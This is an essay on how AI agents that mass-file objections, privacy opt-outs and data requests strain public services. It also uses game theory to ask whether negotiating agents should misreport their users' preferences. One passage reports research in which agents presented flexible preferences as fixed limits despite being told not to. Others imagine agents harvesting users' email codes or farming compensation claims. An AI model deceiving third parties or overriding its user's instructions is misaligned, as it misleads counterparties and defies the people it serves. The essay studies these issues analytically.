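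The resident really did oppose the homes, even if the AI supplied some of the reasons. This may not matter much to a council, because a flood risk is worth knowing about whoever thought of it. It matters more to a developer who wants to make an acceptable offer. If the resident's opposition was never about drainage, the developer might pay to improve it and find that the resident objects as firmly as before.

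### How public bodies have responded

Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with something small such as advice on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for example to detect false medical certificates in Brazil. They added friction in 14 cases. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on an energy plan, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. In 13 cases they made minor changes to the design of part of the service.

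In England, the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* are addressed to chatbots themselves. They tell chatbots to keep most objections to planning applications to 800–1,000 words, to cite only verifiable policies, never to invent case law, and not to encourage bad-faith objections or automated mass submissions. A chatbot that followed them would cut a 20-page letter to two or three pages, but the guidelines are only advice. They also do little to limit the number of letters when each comes from a different person. If the 1,588 Manchester objections had been 900 words each, they would still have totalled 1.4 million words.

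The Planning Inspectorate relies on people to disclose their use of AI. Its guidance, updated in September 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to prepare evidence to say what they used it for, describe their checks and take responsibility for the result, as Haycock explains. Someone who uses AI improperly may have to pay another party's costs. That risk gives people a reason to remove invented court cases, but a strategic objector could meet the disclosure requirement by answering truthfully.

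Councils are also using AI to analyse the comments they receive, including those written by AI. Greater Cambridge's planners and the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI, which summarises responses to consultations on local plans. In the first trial, it cut the time for analysing responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) by MHCLG, the housing ministry that funded the pilot. Five more authorities then cut their analysis time by around 90%. These figures cover only one stage of the work. Some authorities also spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool. Planners in Greenwich found that PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies. In Cambridge, about 5% of respondents to a later consultation opted out of the AI summary, so staff read their comments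 themselves.

Another tool, which the government built with Google DeepMind and others, gives planning officers a first assessment of householder applications, such as those for extensions. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing it. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system* reports that the tool is meant to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four, and that an officer will approve every assessment.

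If such tools work, large numbers of objections will delay a scheme much less, and a resident who hoped to profit from the delay will have less to bargain with. People will still have the same right to object. The main danger is that a summary of 1,588 letters leaves out the one that mentions the flooded lane. The Planning Inspectorate requires councils and applicants that summarise responses with AI to supply the originals too, but an inspector with little time may read only the summary.

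Friction is quicker to introduce than any of these tools. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, whereas redesigning a service may require new laws and years of work. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments could contain most surges, but fear they will choose friction because nothing else is ready in time. Friction would burden some people more than others. Having to attend in person is a small nuisance for a retired homeowner but may cost a shift worker a day's pay. It would also deter many people who could not manage the old paperwork and had only just begun to use the service with a chatbot's help. To avoid this, Schmitz and colleagues urge governments to identify the most exposed services now, while there is still time to expand their capacity.

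## Automated refusal of consent and data-rights requests

One computer can send a request to stop selling someone's data and another can carry it out, because the request, unlike a planning objection, contains no argument that an officer has to read and consider. Software has refused on people's behalf in this way for years, and the results are the best available evidence of what happens when refusing takes almost no effort.

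### One setting for every website

Global Privacy Control is a signal that conveys a user's request that websites not sell or share their personal information. Once the user switches it on, their browser or a browser extension sends it to every site they visit.

Do Not Track, an earlier signal, worked in much the same way but achieved little. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes this to the lack of any means to enforce it. In 2012 Microsoft also turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers argued that they could ignore it because a signal nobody had chosen to send did not express anyone's wishes. Companies could make the same argument about a personal agent that refused everything by default.

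California now requires businesses to honour opt-out signals. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that it had, among other things, ignored one such signal, Global Privacy Control. From 1 January 2027, the state's *AB 566* will require every company that makes a browser to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The law defines a browser as an interactive application that consumers use to find and navigate websites. It is unclear whether that covers an AI agent that browses on its own cloud computer, since the agent does the navigating. The law requires only a setting, so the number of refusals will still depend on how many people turn it on or have an agent do it for them.

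### One form for 650 data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Californians could ask each broker to delete their data, but first they had to know which brokers existed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), about 570 brokers reported their 2024 figures to the state. Of these, 145 received no deletion requests and another 130 received fewer than 100. Cuebiq, which sells location data, processed 26 million.

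Cuebiq explained that its total of 26 million requests includes people's choices to opt out of advertising and refusals passed on by its partners, so the requests may have come from fewer than 26 million people. The same law covered all the brokers, so Cuebiq's higher count probably owes more to automatic forwarding than to people singling it out. The company stayed in business, and a Cuebiq vice president said that it could handle large volumes and did not expect the state's new deletion system to affect it much.

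That system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), opened on 1 January 2026. It lets a Californian send one deletion request to every registered broker, and filling in the form takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). CalPrivacy is the state's privacy agency. The process has four main steps:

1. A separate state system checks that the person lives in California.
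2. The person enters details such as an email address and phone number, which DROP turns into scrambled codes.
3. Each broker downloads the codes at least every 45 days, scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. The broker deletes the matching records, unless an exemption applies, and reports the result to DROP.

If a broker cannot verify a request, it must at least stop selling the person's data. Brokers must also keep a list of people who have requested deletion, so that they do not reacquire the same data from another supplier, as JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains.

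More than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Each form goes to over 650 brokers, for a total of more than 350 million requests. Writing to every broker separately would take one person over 100 hours, at ten minutes per letter. Brokers can process this many requests because they only have to compare lists. At least one broker had deleted data about 99% of the people who signed up, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data about 70% of them. Brokers may keep some information, such as public records.

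Only 30% of data brokers began processing DROP requests in the first week after they were required to on 1 August, White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. From January 2027, brokers will have to check DROP every 30 days instead of every 45, according to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026).

Even so, the 550,000 people who signed up are only about 1.4% of California's population. The state set aside $7.9 million for publicity, or at least $14 for each person it persuaded to sign up. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* describes a quick start, but the total was only about 325,000 by July. It passed 500,000 by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). The August deadline probably drove the increase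 by bringing more attention.

Jason Bier, a lawyer at the data broker Adstra, thinks that regulators misjudge what consumers want. The low numbers are consistent with that view, but a simpler explanation is that most people have never heard of DROP, just as few Americans know they can appeal an insurer's decision. Personal agents could help show which explanation is correct. Bier would be right if most users still declined after their agents told them about DROP and offered to fill in the form.

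California also lets people appoint an authorised agent, a person or business that files privacy requests for them. Consumer Reports launched a free app for this, Permission Slip, in 2023, and companies such as DeleteMe charge for a similar service. Signed permission is enough for an opt-out. For a deletion, the company that holds the data may also ask the person to prove their identity or confirm that they appointed the agent. These checks make it harder for agents to file requests without people's consent, but they also mean people must do some of the work themselves.

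DROP relies partly on a private code that lets its holder review and change a request. CalPrivacy tells people never to share this code, but an AI agent that can read its user's email could probably get it anyway, because DROP emails the code to users who lose it.

### What refusals do to a dataset

Deletions and opt-outs are separable, meaning that each person's request applies only to their own data. If every Californian used DROP, some brokers might have to close, but no resident would have stopped another from choosing to leave their data with the brokers. DROP also doesn't pay anyone to withdraw a request, so people have no reason to pretend they want their data deleted.

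Losing data can still cost a company a great deal. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates, a majority of users refused. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would reduce its sales that year by about $10 billion, or roughly 8% of its 2021 sales. Meta was campaigning against the policy and may have had reason to choose a high figure. It could continue to track users who agreed and show advertisements to everyone.

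The loss can also be smaller than one would expect from the number of refusals. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied travel websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. The number of tracking cookies that a data company could observe fell by 12.5%. But the company could follow the remaining visitors for longer, and advertisers valued them more, which offset much of the loss. A likely reason is that some of the people who now refused used to delete their cookies, so each had looked like several short-lived visitors.

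Who refuses to share their data may affect research more than how many people refuse. Suppose 10% of patients have an illness they prefer to keep private. If 40% of them withhold their records, compared with 5% of everyone else, researchers still have 91.5% of the records. But only 6.6% of the patients in those records have the illness, so the researchers underestimate how common it is by about a third. If the same number of people had refused at random, the estimate would have been right on average, with a margin of error less than 5% wider than with all the records. An agent that refuses for a random half of the population could therefore damage this estimate less than one that only a few people use, if those few are mostly ill.

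AI companies may face the same problem. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments want to let companies train AI models on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", while keeping people's right to object. An agent could send that objection to every AI company. If only some people had such agents, the models would be trained mainly on everyone else's data.

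### Abusive requests under European law

Some data rights take more work to satisfy than removing a name from a list. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, normally free of charge, and complain to a national authority if it does not answer. Handling each request uses some of the recipient's capacity. An organisation or authority may charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and two recent cases concern the meaning of "excessive".

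A man sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 similar complaints about different organisations in about 20 months. He also telephoned regularly with further facts and requests. In 2020 the authority refused to deal with one of the complaints because it considered them excessive. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), case C-416/23, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the number of complaints alone does not justify a refusal, and that the authority has to show that the person had an abusive intention.

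The Court reasoned that someone whose requests are ignored by many organisations has a reason to complain about each one. It also held that governments must give their authorities enough resources to handle the complaints people make. An authority therefore cannot justify refusing someone's complaints by saying that they take up time other people need. If agents increased the number of valid complaints tenfold, governments would have to fund the extra work.

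As an example of possible abuse, the Court described someone who files a huge number of complaints about organisations they have no real connection with, where the content suggests that they want to paralyse the authority. The authority could then charge a fee to cover its costs or refuse to act, as long as it gave reasons and the response was proportionate.

In the second case, a man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and 13 days later asked for the data it held about him. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He said his request was genuine and demanded at least €1,000. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that even a first request can be abusive if the person made it only to create a claim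 for compensation. The company has to prove this, but it may use public evidence that the person has made many similar requests and claims. A German court still had to decide whether this man's request was abusive.

An agent could repeat this scheme on a much larger scale. Suppose it signed its user up for 500 newsletters and asked every company for the user's data. If 5% of the companies missed the deadline and each paid €1,000, the user would collect €25,000. The Court reduced the reward for inventing a grievance by ruling that claimants must show actual damage and get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. People who really want to see their data can still ask for it.

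The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would let organisations reject access requests as abusive if people make them "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Read literally, that wording might cover a dismissed employee who wants documents for a tribunal. The proposal would also make abuse easier to prove, because organisations would have to establish it only to a "reasonable level", according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*.

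The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its own position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, and it appears to be narrower. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. That example would not cover an agent that sent the same letter to 500 companies because its user wanted to know what data they held. Neither version had become law by December 2026, because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position.

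### Who gains when refusals are pooled

People who withhold their data can ask for more in return if they do so together. Suppose a company earns £10 million a year from the records of a million people, and its earnings grow with the square root of the number of records, so each new record adds less than the one before. Losing one person's record costs the company £5 a year. It will not pay that person more than this, however long their agent holds out, and it may not negotiate at all.

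If all one million people refuse together, the company loses the full £10 million, or £10 per person. An organisation that negotiated for everyone could therefore ask for twice as much per person as they could get separately, and the company could not ignore it. But the group would be hard to hold together, because if the company had only 10,000 records left, one more would be worth £50 to it, and members would be tempted to leave and sell. Unlike a blocking refusal, which makes other people's consent worthless, a refusal to share data makes it more valuable.

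When many people refuse at once, they can have a political influence that the same number of scattered refusals might not, even if they remove little data. In 2021 the health service in England planned to collect family doctors' records for research and planning. More than a million people, about 2% of the population, opted out in June alone. The government postponed the scheme and promised that patients who opted out later could have their data deleted. The opt-outs were not the only reason, since doctors and campaigners had also opposed the scheme.

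A browser setting can combine many people's refusals without an organized campaign, which helps to explain the fight over another part of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed machine-readable consent, which would let people accept or refuse tracking once, in their browser or a similar place, and require websites to respect the choice. Sites could not have asked again for at least six months. Google argued that this would lead to a broad rejection of advertising. According to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, the Commission disputed that because users could still accept tracking on individual sites and the rule would not apply to media outlets.

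Publishers also opposed the plan. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal That Threatens Funding* (2026) argues that it would have given browser companies more control over publishers' relationships with their readers. The publishers have a financial interest in tracking, but the concern is reasonable. A company that sets the default for hundreds of millions of people could use that default to bargain with websites, and the people whose refusals gave it that power might receive nothing. The supplier of a popular personal agent would be in the same position.

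The member states removed the browser signal from their position. Rudl reports that they would instead allow more cookies without consent, for example to measure audiences, and stop websites from asking again for four months after someone accepts or refuses. Germany thought three months was enough. The Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and could still try to restore the signal in the negotiations that follow.

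## Whether a personal agent should report its user's preferences sincerely

A Californian who asks data brokers to delete their records gains nothing by pretending to want it, so an agent can pass the request on. But when users can earn money by refusing, honesty may cost them some of it. Suppose again that an owner would sell a house for £300,000 and a developer offers £350,000. The owner's agent could try to get more in at least four ways, and people who argue about whether agents should be honest are often thinking of different ones.

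### Four ways to ask for more

The agent could state a false preference by writing that the owner would not accept less than £450,000. That is a lie, because the agent is asking the developer to believe something untrue. Asking for £450,000 is not a lie, because an asking price is an offer and makes no claim about the least the owner would take.

The agent could keep the owner's reservation value private. If the developer asks for it, the agent can reply that it doesn't discuss minimums. This deceives nobody, and most owners would be annoyed with an agent that revealed it.

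The agent could also refuse the £350,000 without giving a reason. The refusal is strategic, since the owner would have accepted, and the developer may draw the wrong conclusion from it. But a bare "no" isn't a lie, whereas adding that the sale would leave the owner worse off would be.

Finally, the agent could threaten a refusal that the owner does not plan to carry out, for example by writing that the owner will pull out on Friday unless the price rises. This is a lie about the owner's intention. An English court held in 1885 that a person's state of mind is a fact, and that someone can therefore misrepresent it. The same message would be true if the owner had decided to pull out, so a ban on lying can encourage people to make their threats real, as Ana could do with her standing order for the fence.

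Custom excuses some of these lies. In 1968 the business writer Albert Carr compared business to poker, where a bluff wrongs nobody because everybody expects it. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under the official comment, statements about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. This defence works only if both sides know the custom. A developer's negotiator will probably discount the owner's stated minimum, but a neighbour may believe it, and an official may believe the figure given on a form for how much a scheme would cost the resident.

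Liu similarly separates lying from secrecy, using the duties that American law imposes on human agents. The duty of confidentiality requires an agent to keep its user's limit secret, while the duty of candour forbids false factual claims on the user's behalf. In Liu's simulated disputes, one simple program offered evidence, kept the limit secret and appealed to a higher level when told an offer was final. It got the right result without breaching its main duties 92% of the time. A program that never conceded did so only 13% of the time, because the other side walked away in 97% of its cases. Liu had scripted the other side to leave after repeated extreme demands, so a real company might be more patient. Still, the first program shows that an agent can do well for its user without lying about the user's limit.

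### Two residents and a project worth 12

One agent's exaggeration may be harmless when everyone else is honest. Suppose a project is worth £12,000 to a developer, and two residents would each lose £3,000 from it. Each resident reports a loss of either £3,000 or £7,000. The developer pays each of them the reported loss plus £1,000 if the two payments total no more than £12,000. Otherwise the project fails and nobody receives anything.

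If both residents are honest, each receives 4 and ends up 1 better off. If only one exaggerates, the payments are 8 and 4, which add up to exactly 12. The exaggerator gains 5 and the honest neighbour still gains 1. If both exaggerate, the payments would total 16, so the project fails and the total gain of 6 is lost.

A sincere resident therefore earns 1 whatever the neighbour does. A resident who exaggerates earns 5 if the neighbour is sincere and nothing if the neighbour also exaggerates. If the neighbour exaggerates with probability p, a resident who exaggerates earns 5 × (1 − p) on average, which equals 1 when p is 0.8. In the equilibrium where both residents behave alike, each exaggerates with probability 0.8. The deal fails when both exaggerate, which happens 64% of the time.

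The residents gain nothing from bluffing. Each earns 1 on average, which is what each would have earned for certain if both had been honest. The developer's average gain falls from 4 to 0.16.

The same numbers describe a market in which companies sell agents that either exaggerate or don't, and residents meet at random:

| Share of agents that exaggerate | Average gain with a sincere agent | Average gain with an exaggerating agent | Projects that fail |
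|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 5 | Almost none |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A resident does better with an agent that exaggerates as long as fewer than four in five agents do so. Krier expects competition between providers to be the main force that makes agents loyal to their users. In this market, competition would also raise the failure rate to 64%.

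The game has other equilibria, in which one resident exaggerates and the other doesn't. A company that supplied both agents could toss a coin to decide which one exaggerates. The project would always go ahead, and each resident would gain 3 on average. But the developer would gain nothing, so it would have little reason to propose another project.

### The case for an agent that bargains

Loyalty is the most common argument for strategic agents. Krier describes the ideal agent as a "tireless, personal advocate", limited only by the law and its provider's terms. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, has a standard for AI financial products that requires them to treat the consumer's financial interests as their primary objective. Taken literally, that would require an agent to exaggerate in the two-resident game whenever fewer than 80% of the others do.

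However, most people who call for loyal agents are worried about a different conflict, between the user and the companies behind the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but chooses the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call parties with such hidden influence "shadow principals". Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) points out that nobody currently has to disclose these conflicts of interest, and proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents. An agent could fully meet that duty without telling the other side anything false.

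Consumer Reports has worked on the question since at least April 2025, when its innovation lab took part in a workshop at Stanford Law School, described in its *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*. It already had experience filing people's privacy requests through Permission Slip. Under its current programme, described in *CR Innovation Initiative*, it is examining which legal duties agents should owe their users, and it plans prototypes and tests of loyalty. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* extends loyalty to dealings with third parties, in which an agent should be clear about what its user has authorised and avoid compromises that could harm the user.

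*Loyal Agents*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, introduces the organisation's joint project with Stanford, which aims to build agents that act transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests. These aims can conflict when an agent bluffs, because a profitable bluff serves the consumer's interests but isn't transparent to the other party. The law has long dealt with this conflict by requiring human agents to be loyal to their clients and forbidding them to defraud anyone else, and an AI agent could follow the same two rules.

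One argument for letting agents misreport preferences is that it would make the parties more equal. If a developer's agent bargains hard and a resident's agent states the resident's true minimum, the resident may get no more than that minimum. But the resident's agent could prevent much of this harm by keeping the minimum secret, so the argument supports secrecy better than it supports lying. Strategic agents also do not necessarily make people equal. Stocker and Lehr warn of an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skill, and expect people to waste resources on strengthening their bargaining positions. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people on low incomes, similar to public defenders. This would give everyone an agent, but a wealthy developer could still buy a better one.

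A third argument appeals to the user's freedom. An owner may turn down an offer of £350,000 for any reason, and it would be odd to lose that freedom by delegating the negotiation. Krier cites research in which people wanted negotiating agents to reflect their preferred tactics, ethical limits and the reputation they hoped to have. Those findings support an agent that bargains hard if its user likes to bargain hard, but also one that doesn't bluff if its user would be ashamed to.

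### The case for a sincere agent

The main argument for sincerity comes from the two-resident game, where agents who each pursue their user's advantage can destroy a deal that would have helped all of them. One sincere agent can't prevent this, however. If everyone else is honest, its user gives up a gain of 4 by being honest too, so a company that makes its agents sincere asks its customers to give up some of their own gain for a benefit that mostly goes to others. The company might accept this if its rivals had to do the same, which is an argument for a common standard or for changing the payment rule. Sincerity's one private advantage is that it earns the user 1 for certain, which will appeal to someone who can't afford to gamble.

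Sincere agents also protect people whose objections are real. People used to haggling discount each other's claims, which hurts those telling the truth the most. Suppose one resident would lose 3 and the other 7. Their combined loss is 10, so the project is still worthwhile, and honest reports would lead to payments of 4 and 8. But if the developer has learned that most reports of 7 are bluffs, it may offer both residents 4. The second resident then has to refuse, the project fails, and everyone takes that resident for a holdout.

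Many users never asked their agent to bluff. Pan and colleagues found agents presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit even when the user had told them not to. The user may be legally responsible for such a claim, and has to live next to the people who received it. Agents could ask users what they want, but the wording of the question matters. Nearly everyone will say yes to "Shall I get you the best price?", but fewer may agree to "May I say that you would refuse £350,000, although you would accept it?" In the dice experiments, people were much more honest when they had to spell out each false report.

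It isn't always clear what a sincere report would be. People often demand more to give up what they own than they would pay to acquire it. Someone might pay no more than £300,000 for a house like their own but refuse to leave theirs for less than £400,000. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully. If the owner would turn down £390,000, then £400,000 is their reservation value, and an agent that reported £300,000 would also misrepresent its user.

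### When honesty costs nothing

An agent's loyalty to its user conflicts with honesty only under procedures where reporting the user's true preferences would disadvantage the user. It helps to distinguish what the user tells the agent from what the agent tells everyone else.

The revelation principle, which showed earlier why haggling cannot escape the theorems about large groups, concerns the first of these. Its proof is short:

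1. Take any procedure, however complicated, and suppose that each person has a best strategy given what the others do.
2. Build a machine that asks each person for their true preferences and then plays that strategy for them.
3. Suppose somebody could gain by lying to the machine. The machine would then play a strategy that suits different preferences, and the person could have gained by playing that strategy in the original procedure.
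4. That contradicts the first step, so nobody can gain by lying to the machine.

In the two-resident game, each resident would tell the machine that their loss is 3, and the machine would report 7 to the developer with probability 0.8. Neither resident can do better by misleading the machine. But the deal still fails 64% of the time, because the machine now bluffs for them. The principle shows that people lose nothing by being honest with a perfect agent, but it doesn't determine what that agent will tell others.

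Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent serves its user best by reporting truthfully. Suppose the developer makes each of the two residents a single fixed offer of 5 and goes ahead only if both accept. A resident who would lose 3 from the project gains 2 by accepting, and pretending to lose 7 could only block the deal. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between loyalty and honesty. Each resident gains 2 and so does the developer, which leaves all three better off than in the equilibrium with exaggeration.

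The drawback is that a resident who truly lost 7 would turn down 5, so the project would fail even if the neighbour lost only 3.

A rule must also actually be strategy-proof, not just described that way. In Krier's bargaining club, owners privately enter their minimums and all receive the same price. Krier argues that overstating a minimum therefore doesn't increase an owner's payment. That is true only if an owner's own number can't affect the price. If the club asked for the highest minimum on everyone's behalf, a resident who entered 6 instead of 3 would raise both payments from 3 to 6, and the total would still fit within 12.

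### Misinforming one's own agent

The revelation principle assumes that an agent plays its user's best strategy. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies simpler agents, which play the same game many times and gradually adjust to how the others have behaved. The model resembles online advertising, where an advertiser enters a few figures into a website and software bids in a long series of auctions.

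In one of their examples, scaled up to whole numbers, two firms make the same product at a cost of £60 a unit. The price in pounds is 120 minus the total number of units they make. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| Cost that each firm reports to its agent | Units made | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report £60 (the truth) | 20 and 20 | £80 | £400 and £400 |
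| First reports £45, second reports £60 | 30 and 15 | £75 | £450 and £225 |
| Both report £48 | 24 and 24 | £72 | £288 and £288 |

When the first firm understates its cost, its agent produces more. The rival's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the lower price. The first firm's agent would not have found this strategy itself, because it never considers how the other agent will react. But the second firm can do the same. If each firm gives the false figure that is best against the other's, both report £48 and earn less than if they had been honest.

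Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users can gain by misreporting their preferences to their own agents, even when they have a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. In a companion paper, they found that this can happen with learning agents even in second-price auctions. An auction rule can therefore be strategy-proof when people bid directly but not when learning software bids for them. In auctions where winners pay their own bids, users did best to tell their agents the truth.

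These results cover simple learning programs in games that repeat many times. An owner who sells one house isn't playing a repeated game. A current AI agent can also reason about how others will react, so its user may have less reason to mislead it. Users seem more likely to mislead agents that bid or file every week under the same rule. Doing so isn't always harmful, since both users in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games were better off after misinforming their agents.

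Rules that require an agent to be honest cannot stop it from passing on its user's lies. If an owner falsely tells the agent that £450,000 is the lowest price they will accept, even a scrupulously honest agent will repeat that figure in good faith.

### Sincere users among sophisticated ones

Sincere and strategic agents will probably deal with each other for some time under rules that reward strategy. In a 2008 paper on school choice, the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez studied a similar mixture of sincere families, who always submit their true rankings of schools, and sophisticated families, who submit whatever ranking gets them the best place.

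Pathak and Sönmez proved that under the Boston rule, a sincere child in effect loses priority to every sophisticated child at any school the sincere child doesn't rank first. In the earlier example, Ella honestly listed North first and so lost the place at South to Finn.

Sophisticated families do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance, so they have a reason to defend it. When Boston considered changing the rule in 2005, a member of a parents' group that shared advice on ranking strategies asked officials to keep it and to help every family choose a good strategy. The city adopted deferred acceptance instead, arguing that a strategy-proof rule would protect parents who didn't strategise or did it badly.

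Personal agents could now provide the universal advice that the parent wanted. But Sönmez and Haluk Ergin showed in 2006 that even if every family were sophisticated and fully informed, no equilibrium could give the children better places than they would get by submitting honest lists under deferred acceptance. Giving every family a strategic agent would therefore at best match deferred acceptance, and in practice some agents would be better than others. Companies that sell the best agents might still oppose switching to deferred acceptance, because it would make their advantage worthless.

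How much strategic reporting harms sincere users depends on the rule. In the two-resident game, a sincere resident earns 1 whether or not the neighbour exaggerates, and the developer pays the exaggerator's extra money. With school places, a sophisticated family's gain can come directly at a sincere family's expense.

### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that by default a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties. A user can override this with an explicit instruction, but a model should not infer permission from context. "Get me the best price" would therefore not allow an agent to invent a minimum price. "Tell them I won't take less than £450,000" apparently would allow it to state that figure, even if the user would accept less, although OpenAI warns that using a model's output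 to mislead others may break its usage policies. For agents that act in the world, the document lists deception among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation. It also forbids an agent from exceeding the agreed scope of its task, even when that seems to be in the user's interest, which should rule out filing objections the user did not ask for.

The same rule counts deliberate silence as a lie if it would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It covers only the user's understanding, so an agent can presumably withhold its user's reservation value from a buyer. These provisions come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rule on lying. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

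Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists honesty, as part of being ethical, ahead of helpfulness, and treats it as close to an absolute rule. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may decline to reveal things. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should therefore refuse if a user tells it to lie about the lowest offer they would accept, but the user could tell it to keep the real figure secret.

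Both approaches have a drawback. Under OpenAI's approach, users who know they can authorise a bluff may do better than those who never think of it, much like Boston's sophisticated parents. Under Anthropic's, a user who wants to bluff can still switch to another company's agent or give Claude a false figure.

Neither company's rule on lying stops an agent from refusing an offer that its user would accept, because a refusal need not contain a false statement. Suppose the developer in the two-resident game asked "What payment do you want?" instead of "How much would you lose?" A resident who answered 8 would be telling the truth. The payments would be the same as before, so each resident would still ask for too much with probability 0.8, and the project would still fail 64% of the time.

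## Payment rules that make an exaggerated refusal costly

A ban on lying does not stop an agent from asking for too much, but a payment rule might. Under an ideal rule, everyone would do best to report truthfully, nobody would lose by taking part, the deal would need no outside money, and every worthwhile deal would go ahead. No rule can achieve all of this when many people each hold a veto, as the airfield example showed. *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) proves that no strategy-proof rule can achieve it even for two owners, under mild conditions on how the rule divides the money.

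Every proposal therefore involves a trade-off. A tax on self-assessed prices and a rule called Concordance can both leave people worse off than if they had kept what they owned. Grossman and colleagues' proposal protects every owner but lets many good deals fail. A bargaining club fails either to ensure honesty or to protect its most reluctant member, depending on how it shares the money. An offer that lapses if anyone refuses works only if people believe it will lapse.

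### Taxing the price an owner declares

*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) proposes that owners regularly report the value of their property to a public registry. Owners would pay a percentage of that value in tax each year and would have to sell to anyone who offered that price. Posner and Weyl call this a Harberger tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger, who suggested it in the 1960s. Posner explains in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* that nobody would value their house at one cent, because somebody would buy it at that price. The tax discourages owners from overstating the value.

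Suppose a plot is worth £100,000 to its owner, and the only buyer is equally likely to value it at any amount from nothing to £200,000. If the owner asks for p thousand pounds, the buyer accepts with probability (200 − p)/200. Without a tax, the owner's average gain is (p − 100)(200 − p)/200, which is highest when p is 150. A tax at rate t costs the owner t × p whether or not the plot sells, which lowers the best price to 150 − 100t.

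| Tax rate | Declared price | Chance of a sale | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £150,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | £140,000 | 30% | 84% |
| 25% | £125,000 | 37.5% | 94% |
| 50% | £100,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | £80,000 | 60% | 96% |

The owner declares an honest price only when the tax rate is 50%, which is also the chance that the plot sells at that price. Adding £1 to an honest price earns the owner an extra £1 if the plot sells, but it adds t pounds of tax whether or not it sells, where t is the tax rate. The expected gain therefore equals the extra tax when t equals the chance of a sale. At a tax rate of 70%, the owner declares too low a price, and some buyers take the plot even though it is worth more to the owner than to them.

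An annual tax could be much lower, because buyers do not turn up every year. If one came every ten years on average, a rate of 5% a year would produce honest valuations in this example. Posner and Weyl suggest 5% to 10% a year for most assets. They treat the rate as a compromise, since the tax also discourages improvements. An owner whose new kitchen adds £10,000 to the value of a house would pay another £500 to £1,000 in tax every year. A rate below the ideal can still achieve most of the benefit, because in the table half of the ideal tax recovers three-quarters of the lost gains.

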